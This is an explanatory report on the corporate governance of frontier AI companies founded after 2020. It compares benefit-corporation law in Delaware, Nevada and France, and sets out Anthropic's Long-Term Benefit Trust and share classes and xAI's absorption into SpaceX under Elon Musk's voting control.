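# Corporate governance of frontier AI companies founded after 2020

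## Legal forms, voting rights and what benefit-corporation law requires

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who runs a company, who can replace them and whose interests they must serve. At frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, it has also become a safety question because some founders have tried to write caution into the company's legal structure. The law scholars Fan and Nguyen find that concerns about AI safety underlie the corporate structures of Anthropic, xAI and their older rival OpenAI.

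Five companies founded after 2020 have made quite different choices. Two of them reached the stock market in 2026, and the other three remain private. The rocket company SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

| Company | Founded | Founders | Legal form in December 2026 | Who can elect a board majority |
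|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five others | Delaware public benefit corporation, listed | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, though one of its four seats also needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control |
| xAI | March 2023 | Elon Musk, with a team of researchers | Part of SpaceX, a listed company without benefit status | Elon Musk, through supervoting shares in SpaceX |
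| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | For-profit corporation, unlisted | Not public |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Mira Murati and several former OpenAI colleagues | Public benefit corporation, unlisted | Murati and the founding team, by press accounts of their supervoting shares |
| Mistral AI | April 2023 | Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix | French simplified company (SAS), unlisted | Depends on the company's own articles, since French law leaves the matter open |

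### How control works in a startup

The board of directors hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Shareholders elect the directors and otherwise have little say in the business. American directors owe the company and its shareholders a legal duty of care and loyalty, called a fiduciary duty. A director breaches loyalty by steering a contract to his own firm, and breaches care by approving a merger without reading about it. Courts otherwise rarely second-guess a board, a practice known as the business judgment rule.

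Shareholders' votes need not be proportional to their ownership, because a company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, can create several share classes with different rights. Founders often hold supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. Other shareholders may have no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), holders of the company's Class N stock are mainly strategic business partners and generally cannot vote.

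Venture investors usually buy preferred shares and negotiate the right to appoint a director and to veto certain decisions, typically a sale of the company or the issue of new shares that would rank above theirs. Anthropic's terms before its listing were fairly mild. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted seven board seats, one of which the preferred shareholders filled. If that director withheld approval from certain share issues, such as a new employee stock plan, the charter protected investors against dilution. An earlier version of the charter required the consent of either that director or 61% of the board for some decisions.

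When a company lists, its preferred shares normally convert into common stock, and the private investors' board seats and vetoes lapse with them. Anyone can then buy shares, and the company has to publish its accounts every quarter. Stock-exchange rules also require a majority of independent directors, except at a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic describes itself as a controlled company because its founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the general vote. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks publicity may matter as much as any of the formal governance rules. He says in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that investors in a public company will ask a lot of questions and that the company will want to answer them.

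### The Delaware statute

All of the above applies to any American startup, but a public benefit corporation (PBC) has additional requirements. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company and a public purpose stated in its charter. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, created the form in 2013. The current rules are in eight short sections, 361 to 368, of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*.

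A public benefit corporation (PBC) has to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The benefit can be a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative effect, on any group of people or interests other than stockholders as such. Anthropic's is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, but the definition is loose enough that a company could name literature or the health of a river.

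The central duty is in Section 365, which says the board "shall" manage the company in a way that balances the three interests. The section does not rank the interests or set a minimum weight for any of them, so a board that gives safety 5% of the weight and a board that gives it 95% can both claim to have balanced them.

The same section then shields directors in several ways:

- They owe no duty to the people who benefit from the public purpose, or to those whom the company's conduct affects. Someone harmed by a model therefore has no claim under this statute.
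- A balancing decision satisfies their fiduciary duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".
- Owning company stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest.
- Absent a conflict, a failure to balance is neither bad faith nor disloyalty, unless the charter makes it so. This matters for money, because Delaware charters usually excuse directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.

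The reporting requirements are also light. At least every two years, the company must give stockholders a statement of its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of its success. The board chooses the objectives and standards. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or hire an outside assessor, though its charter can require both.

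Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and at an unlisted company the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company they need either 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Two percent of that is $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, which is about 24,100 shares at the offer price. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a first-day close just above $97, at which about 20,600 shares would be enough. Listing therefore made a suit far easier to start. Shareholders of an unlisted PBC worth $10 billion would together need $200 million of stock.

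Until 2020, under Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), an ordinary company needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), and a PBC needed the same approval to stop being one. Legislators removed both rules in 2020. In that year's version, Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), section 363 deals only with nonprofit corporations. Lawmakers wanted to make it easier to become a PBC, but the change also made it easier to stop being one. The general rule for charter amendments now applies, so the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it. Unless the charter sets a higher bar, a founder with just over half the votes can supply the whole shareholder majority, although the board must still act first.

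### Nevada and France

xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's counterpart to Delaware's public benefit corporation. The *Benefit Corporations* chapter of the Nevada Revised Statutes is stricter than Delaware's law in some respects and weaker in others.

Every Nevada benefit corporation must pursue a general public benefit, defined as a material positive impact on society and the environment taken as a whole. Its directors must consider the interests of employees, customers, the community and the environment, among others, but they need not put any of them first. Each year the company must send shareholders a report and post it on its website. In the report, the board must state whether, in its opinion, the company failed in any material respect to pursue its purpose and, if so, how.

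Nevada law requires a benefit corporation to measure itself against a standard written by an independent body, but it expressly requires no outside audit or certification. The Decoder overstated the requirement when it reported, at the time of xAI's incorporation, that an outsider would have to assess the company's compliance every year.

For a large listed company, enforcement is narrower than in Delaware. A shareholder needs 2% of a class or series of shares to sue, without Delaware's alternative of holding $2 million in shares. An owner of 5% of a parent company can also sue, as can anyone the company's articles or bylaws authorize. Any director can sue without owning shares, a right Delaware does not provide. Neither the company nor its directors pay damages for failing to create a public benefit. At most, the court can order compliance and make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's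 costs.

Nevada is clearly tougher on the vote to give up benefit-corporation status. Two-thirds of every class and series must agree, including classes that normally cannot vote. A founder whose supervoting shares would decide any ordinary vote can still be blocked by a few investors who hold a separate class. But only shareholders have this protection, so nobody else can object if investors and founders all want to drop the status.

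Mistral is a French *société par actions simplifiée* (SAS), a simplified company whose founders and investors write most of the governance rules themselves. The law requires a president, who represents the company to outsiders, but not a board. Shares may carry multiple votes, and the articles set out who appoints whom. An SAS cannot list its shares on a regulated market, so Mistral would have to change its legal form before following Anthropic toward a public listing.

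Since 2019, French law has required every company's managers to consider the social and environmental stakes of its activity. A company can also choose to become a *société à mission*. It must then write a purpose and social or environmental objectives into its articles, set up a monitoring committee that includes at least one employee, and submit to checks by an independent body. The Delaware and Nevada statutes require no such outside check. A court can order a company that misses its objectives to stop using the label, which is a small penalty. Mistral is not known to have adopted the status.

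### Two boards and one dangerous model

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes a model launch in which the company has promised customers delivery and reserved computing capacity, but the safety team wants more testing and the finance chief foresees a shortfall for the quarter. Suppose two listed companies, each worth $1.5 trillion, face this in the same week. Careful Co.'s board delays the model for three months and loses several billion dollars in sales, while Quick Co.'s board releases its model at once.

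In Delaware, a shareholder with $2 million of stock could sue Careful's directors for neglecting the stockholders' financial interests. The directors would almost certainly win by producing minutes showing that they read the safety team's findings and a revenue forecast, and that none of them stood to gain from the delay. The same shareholder could sue Quick's directors for neglecting the public, but the people most exposed to Quick's model could not. Quick's directors would probably win too, with minutes showing that they read the same findings, discussed the good the model might do and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

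In Nevada, a shareholder would need $30 billion of stock to sue if the company had a single class of shares, so a director who was outvoted is the more likely plaintiff. That director would face the rule that no interest has priority over another and a legal presumption that boards act in good faith.

A French SAS cannot list its shares on a stock exchange, so the plaintiff would be a private investor, an employee with shares or one of the founders. A shareholder with a single share can sue the president on the company's behalf but must prove a fault in management, and a reasoned choice about timing is unlikely to count as one. If the company were a *société à mission*, a prosecutor or any interested person could also ask a court to remove that label.

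Delaware directors can face liability if they make no effort to monitor safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the complaint plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI company's board that received no safety reports would be in a similar position. This duty also binds directors of ordinary Delaware corporations, so it does not depend on benefit-corporation status. A director whose bonus depended on the launch date would also lose the protection for disinterested decisions.

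### Does the status bind anyone?

If both boards win, it is unclear what the balancing duty adds. One view is that it only gives permission. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside counsel who designed Anthropic's arrangement, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the PBC form "allows" a board to pursue all three interests at once. The statute uses "shall", so "allows" formally understates the duty, but in practice a duty that almost no plaintiff can enforce works much like a permission.

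Benefit-corporation law lets directors consider interests other than shareholders', but this may make little difference in daily business. An ordinary board can already pay for safety testing if it can argue that a disaster would hurt shareholders in the long run. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita have argued that directors will favor shareholders even when free to consider other interests, because investors elect them and their pay often depends on the share price.

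The opposing view is that benefit status changes how directors behave, above all when someone offers to buy the company. Once an ordinary Delaware board decides to sell for cash, it generally has to seek the best price. Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis argues, refusing his offer would have breached their fiduciary duties because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest against the premium.

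This second view seems right about takeovers, because the legal rule there does differ, but the permission view fits the statute better for the decision to release a model. The takeover advantage is also smaller where founders hold a majority of the general vote, because they can already block a hostile bidder.

There is little evidence on how PBCs behave. Listed PBCs before Anthropic include the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, which converted in 2021. Ortutay notes that all are much smaller than Anthropic. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) described Anthropic as about to become the most valuable company with the designation. None of the smaller companies has faced a choice like the one facing Careful and Quick.

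*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) focuses on people rather than legal form. It studies directors and trustees who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Fried and Reiter see not only the usual risk that such people give in to financial pressure, but also a risk that they go too far in pursuing the mission. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a self-perpetuating board with power over the brand's social mission. In July 2021 that board announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed. In 2022 it gave the licensee everything needed to sell the ice cream there in perpetuity, the opposite of what the board wanted. Fried and Reiter interpret the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman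 in 2023 as another example of this risk.

The comparison covers only two cases, and Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. It is still useful because in both cases the directors' power came from how they got their seats and had little to do with PBC law. OpenAI's for-profit arm has since become a PBC. According to a summary of *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the PBC's directors must ignore investors entirely on safety and security matters. The Delaware statute contains no such rule, so a company that wants a firmer duty has to write one itself.

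### Safety duties under any corporate form

Some safety duties apply regardless of a company's charter. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and responds to severe risks from its models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

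For Quick Co., this is a more serious threat than a shareholder suit. If its published framework promised three months of testing, releasing early would break the law, and enforcing the law would not require owning shares. But the company writes its own framework and can revise it if it publishes the change and the reasons for it. A lab with little revenue is exempt from the framework duty, even if it has large computing resources. The law's future also depends on the federal government, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

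The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is incorporated. The rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice. Anthropic signed the whole code, as did Mistral, which had lobbied for lighter rules. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

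## Anthropic: the Trust, the founders' share and the board

Anthropic's charter gives its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, which is so broad that much depends on who interprets it. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) divides the purpose into five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and having law back up safety practice everywhere. The company plans to publish such a report every year, which is more than Delaware requires. It still assesses its own performance, though the report ends with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects directors through a special share.

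### How the Trust works

Anthropic created the Trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company amended its charter at the close of its Series C funding round to add Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. Class T stock carries the right to elect directors, but it earns no money and has no vote on ordinary shareholder business.

The Trust's right to elect directors grew in stages. Morley and colleagues describe a board of five on which the Trust would elect one director at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, dates the second seat to July 2024 and the third to November 2024. The preferred stockholders elected one of the other two directors, and the common stockholders elected the other. Since February 2026 the Trust has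 had the right to elect four directors on an enlarged board of seven, and the common stockholders have had two seats.

The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. Examples in loops include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Notice does not give the trustees power to veto an action, so those who opposed one would have to work through the directors they elect.

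The Trust is legally a "purpose trust", meaning that its trustees manage it to further a goal. It has no beneficiaries who could sue a trustee for neglecting them, as they could in an ordinary trust, so its founding agreement has to specify who can enforce it.

The Trust has five trustee positions. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and that sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Shareholders have no say in the choice.

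### The trustees and directors so far

The first five trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Jason Matheny of the think tank RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Shah, now the chair, is the only one of the five who is still a trustee.

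*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three others serving in October 2026. Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security, joined in 2025. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined in the summer of 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The fifth position was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

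Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, to the Trust on January 21. On August 4 the company named him its first chief global affairs officer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). He had left the Trust by October at the latest, almost certainly because trustees must be independent of management.

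The board has changed just as much.

| Director | Background | Elected by | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Common stockholders, now the general vote | Current |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president, chairs the board | Common stockholders, now the general vote | Current |
| Yasmin Razavi | Spark Capital, an investor | Preferred stockholders | On the board until the run-up to the listing, which ended the preferred stockholders' right to a seat |
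| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | The Trust | May 2024 to May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The Trust | Since May 2025, lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | The Trust | Since February 2026 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis | The Trust | Since April 2026 |

The Trust could have elected a majority of the board from November 2024, but its directors first outnumbered the others when Narasimhan joined. Kreps resigned the next month, and loops guesses that the reason was a conflict of interest. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. The Trust's majority, which Anthropic's governance is best known for, therefore existed in practice for only a few weeks.

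The Trust had not replaced Kreps by October 7, and the reports of the November listing name no successor. It is also unclear who will fill a second seat. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on a draft of the filing, the general vote would elect the two Amodeis and a third director whom Anthropic had yet to name.

### Five classes of stock

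Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The offering included 1.127 billion shares, roughly 6% of the company, counting the extra shares the underwriters took and a small number sold by existing holders (Anthropic, 2026). The listing brought in a new charter with five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary holders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes | Does not convert into another class |
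| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Trust, one share | Elects the Class T directors, a majority of the board | No | No expiry date |
| F | An LLC (limited liability company) owned by the seven co-founders, one share | 50.1% of the general vote | No | Ends after fewer than three founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days |
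| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No | Employees lose it if they join a competitor |

The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of every director the Trust does not pick. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the Class F votes. If they can't reach a majority, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

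New stock cannot dilute Class F, and a founder could give away 98% of his or her shares and still have a say in it. But founders lose their place in the LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Including those, at the offer price and valuation, brings the founders' actual share of the general vote closer to 57%. Dario Amodei can cast a few more votes because two charities have irrevocably given him the votes of their Anthropic shares, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

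If Class F ends, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. A buyer would then need several annual elections to replace the directors.

### Seven seats and a disputed release

In practice, the founders fill three of the seven seats through the general vote, and the Trust alone fills another three. The Trust also nominates the seventh director, but Ortutay reports that it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, to appoint or remove that person. If the committee refuses, the nominee needs the approval of employees voting their Class E stock.

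KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's nominating committee does not have to be independent, because Anthropic is a controlled company, and that Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

Suppose a new model is ready, the founders want to release it, and the trustees want six more months of testing. The trustees cannot order a delay, because they elect directors and do not run the company. Management will go ahead unless the board stops it, and with every seat filled that takes four votes. Assume that the three founder-elected directors back the release and the three whom the Trust elected alone back the delay. (They might not, since directors do not take orders from the trustees.)

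- **The seventh seat is empty.** The vote is three to three. A motion to delay fails without a majority, so the model goes out.
- **The seventh director favors delay.** The vote is four to three, and the board can hold the model back or even replace the chief executive.
- **The seventh director favors release.** The vote is three to four. The Trust would want to replace that director, but doing so needs the same outside consent.
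- **The Trust tries to fill an empty seat with a supporter of delay.** The nominating committee can refuse, and then the employees decide.

The founders can get their way even more easily if they want to delay a model's release and the Trust wants to go ahead. They run the company, so they can hold the model back, and the Trust would again need a fourth vote to force them to release it.

The founders would probably win a dispute over a single release, at least while the seventh seat is empty or its occupant sides with them. The employees are an unusual swing vote. They know the technology and many joined because of the mission, but their wealth depends on the share price and their managers want the launch. There is no precedent for judging which of these would matter more.

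Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as Class F lasts, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust gains influence once enough founders have left. Until then, its main power is to replace three directors whenever it likes, which lets it gradually shape what the board hears and asks.

### The critics and the published agreement

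For three years the public could not read the agreement that governs the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another AI Lab Watch post, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Its main objection was to "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later identified some of the voting thresholds in the charter but still expressed concern.

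There is a decent argument for a failsafe, since trustees who choose their own successors could go badly wrong, as Fried and Reiter describe, and someone needs a way to correct them. Anthropic has also presented the Trust as an experiment. But neither point explains why the terms had to be secret. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed on October 22, 2026.

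Anthropic published the agreement four days later with its registration statement, which settled the complaint about secrecy and largely answered the question about overrides. If Mowshowitz is right, critics were correct that others can overrule the trustees, but that power belongs to founders and employees acting together, whereas the critics had mostly worried about investors.

The agreement also showed who can enforce it, which gave critics a new objection. To sue, an outside shareholder or group needs at least 10% of the voting power, excluding the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own. Sharma notes that they must have held this stake for a year and must keep it throughout the lawsuit. At the offer price, 10% of the Class A stock is worth about $100 billion, whereas a shareholder needs only $2 million of stock to sue over the balancing duty. The trustees, the company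 and the Founder LLC can each enforce the agreement without meeting the 10% threshold. This helps if management defies the Trust, but does little if the trustees are passive.

Publication did not fix the slow appointments. The Trust did not elect its first director until May 2024, and it then left Kreps's seat empty for months. People with the right experience and no conflicts are presumably hard to find, but an empty seat is harmful when the board is evenly split.

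It also did not change who the trustees are. Anthropic's filing describes a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety, as Christiano had. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Anthropic can reply that the problem is broad. In Anthropic's (2026) announcement of Bernanke's appointment, Daniela Amodei said that his judgment would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. That seems reasonable for one seat of five, but it is a weaker defense of having no AI safety specialist, particularly if trustees have to judge a technical risk assessment.

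Stubbs is a former adviser on generative AI at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he helped the university secure access to AI models, including Anthropic's Claude. This is a mild connection to the company, and no evidence suggests that it affected his selection.

### What Amazon and Google can do

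After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, before the underwriters' extra shares slightly diluted both stakes. Both companies hold non-voting Class N stock, so they share in profits and can sell their shares but cannot vote for directors. The law gives them a vote in a few cases, such as a charter amendment that would specifically harm their class. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and the buyer can vote them.

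Rijo also reports that the agreements filed in October cap Amazon's stake at 12%. The final figure is higher, so the cap presumably excludes some of Amazon's holdings.

Contracts give suppliers a different kind of influence. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash rent for computing equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach. AMD's commitment to buy up to $5 billion of stock depends on the delivery and deployment of its chips. Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Anthropic blacked out those targets in the public version. About $10 billion of that funding remained available after Google bought stock in November.

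These terms matter for safety because a delayed model earns nothing. If a six-month delay pushed revenue below one of Google's targets, Anthropic could lose access to funding without Google casting a vote. Zinner cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Anthropic also has enough money to absorb some lost revenue for now. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private share sale, while about $71 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the year from September 30. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion, so the money would not last through a long loss of revenue.

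### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The framework created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees how the company carries out the policy. Under the 2024 version, the officer approved training and deployment decisions, reviewed major contracts for consistency with the policy, handled staff reports of violations and told the board about serious ones. Sam McCandlish held the post first, and Jared Kaplan succeeded him in October 2024. Both co-founded Anthropic and so were initial members of the Founder LLC.

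Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests whether the model could help cyberattackers. A board committee on safety and risk, made up of Liddell and Narasimhan in October 2026, helps oversee the process. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company's Risk Report, its written assessment of the dangers, is adequate and whether the resulting plans for development or deployment can proceed.

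An exception applies when Anthropic wants to proceed largely because its systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' AI already poses. Both the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report. Unlike in the disputed release, a three-to-three board vote would block the model, and the trustees could also block it by themselves.

How much protection this provides depends on when the exception applies. A report could mention competitors' models while resting its conclusion on Anthropic's own safeguards, in which case the two executives could approve it alone. Sharma asks who ensures that the company obtains the required approvals before it goes ahead. The requirement is also in a company policy rather than the charter, so Anthropic can change it without a shareholder vote.

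## xAI: from benefit corporation to a part of SpaceX

At Anthropic, seven founders share control of the general vote and a trust elects much of the board. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has never had a comparable check on Elon Musk's power. For its first year, however, it had a legal duty to consider the public.

### Fourteen months as a benefit corporation

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, so it had to consider the public's interests and post a yearly benefit report. xAI is not known to have published one. According to state records, it was no longer a benefit corporation by May 9, 2024, so at most one report had come due.

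The change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported on the Nevada records. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* noted that xAI dropped the status while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its public mission. In May 2025, a year after the change, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation, as did Marc Toberoff, Musk's lawyer in the OpenAI case, who may not have known about the change.

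xAI is not known to have given a reason. It announced a $6 billion funding round less than three weeks after the date in the records, so investors may have preferred an ordinary company. That is a guess, and Anthropic has raised far more as a PBC. In any case, under Nevada's two-thirds rule, any investors with a share class of their own must have gone along with it.

### Two mergers and a listing

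| Date | What happened | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|
| March 28, 2025 | xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter | Musk controlled both companies before and after; the combined company did not take up benefit status |
| February 2, 2026 | SpaceX, a Texas corporation, bought xAI | xAI's shareholders became SpaceX shareholders, and SpaceX's board became responsible for Grok |
| June 12, 2026 | SpaceX's shares began trading | The public got shares with one vote each, while Musk kept shares with ten |

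Musk was on both sides of each merger. The first valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, and the second valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Before the second merger, SpaceX had supplied nearly half of a $5 billion equity round at xAI in 2025, according to Verdict.

SpaceX (2026) put the gross proceeds of its listing at about $85.7 billion. The commonly quoted figure of $75 billion leaves out the extra shares that the underwriters bought. The AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). In October, after President Trump called for the term "super intelligence", Musk said it would become SpaceXSI. Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, found no date for the change.

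### Musk's votes and the board

Musk had about 82.3% of the votes after the listing, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its share counts imply that he held about 46% of the stock, including 1.3 billion restricted shares that he could vote but had not yet earned. Without those shares, his stake was closer to 40%.

Those restricted shares carry about a fifth of the votes in the company. Most of them vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a Mars colony of at least one million people. The rest replaced an award that xAI had given Musk, and vest based on market value and data centers in space. None of the conditions concerns AI safety. Musk would still have a large majority of the votes without these shares.

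Musk owns more than 90% of the Class B stock, which carries ten votes per share. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five of eight. All shareholders vote together on the other three, so Musk decides those seats too.

| Director | Main position | Seat |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX | Class B |
| Gwynne Shotwell | President of SpaceX | Class B |
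| Antonio Gracias | Head of the investment firm Valor | Class B |
| Donald Harrison | Executive at Google | Class B |
| Luke Nosek | Head of the venture firm Gigafund | Class B |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | Venture investor and Tesla director | All shareholders |
| Randy Glein | Venture investor | All shareholders |
| Steve Jurvetson | Venture investor and former Tesla director | All shareholders |

SpaceX counts five of the eight directors as independent under Nasdaq's rules: Harrison, Nosek, Ehrenpreis, Glein and Jurvetson. It does not count Gracias, whose firm leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts worth about $20 billion over their full terms, which gives him a financial interest in how much computing xAI uses. Nosek sat on the board of the AI lab DeepMind before Google bought it, but no director is a specialist in AI safety.

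The prospectus provided for an audit committee and a committee for pay and nominations, but not one for AI safety, though the board can create one at any time. The audit committee oversees legal compliance, which would include compliance with California's law on safety frameworks, a narrower job than judging whether a model is safe.

### What outside shareholders can do

In 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 29, which, as The Texas Lawbook explains, gave companies new ways to limit shareholder litigation. SpaceX used them fully:

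- Shareholders need 3% of the stock to bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf. At the offer price that was about $53 billion.
- Anyone who wants to put a proposal to a vote needs 3% of the voting shares, must hold them for six months, and must solicit holders of 67% of the voting power. Nobody can reach 67% without asking Musk.
- Most disputes must go to the Texas Business Court or, if another court won't transfer a case there, to arbitration in Houston. Shareholders give up jury trials and can bring class actions only if SpaceX agrees.
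- A plaintiff must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.

The restrictions on where and how to sue also cover claims against Musk as a controlling shareholder, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). But the standard of proof may matter most in a safety case. A claim like the one that went ahead in Delaware against the ice cream maker's directors would probably fail against SpaceX's directors unless they had knowingly broken the law.

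Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* observes that a derivative claim is the suit a controlled company "most predictably draws", which makes the 3% ownership threshold for bringing one especially valuable to Musk. Fortune (2026) concluded that only Musk was likely to own enough stock to bring such a claim. This is slightly overstated, because Valor's funds held about 3.8% and shareholders can combine their stakes. But Gracias runs Valor, and assembling $53 billion of stock from scattered holders would be very hard. At Anthropic, by comparison, a holder of $2 million of stock can sue over the company's balancing duty.

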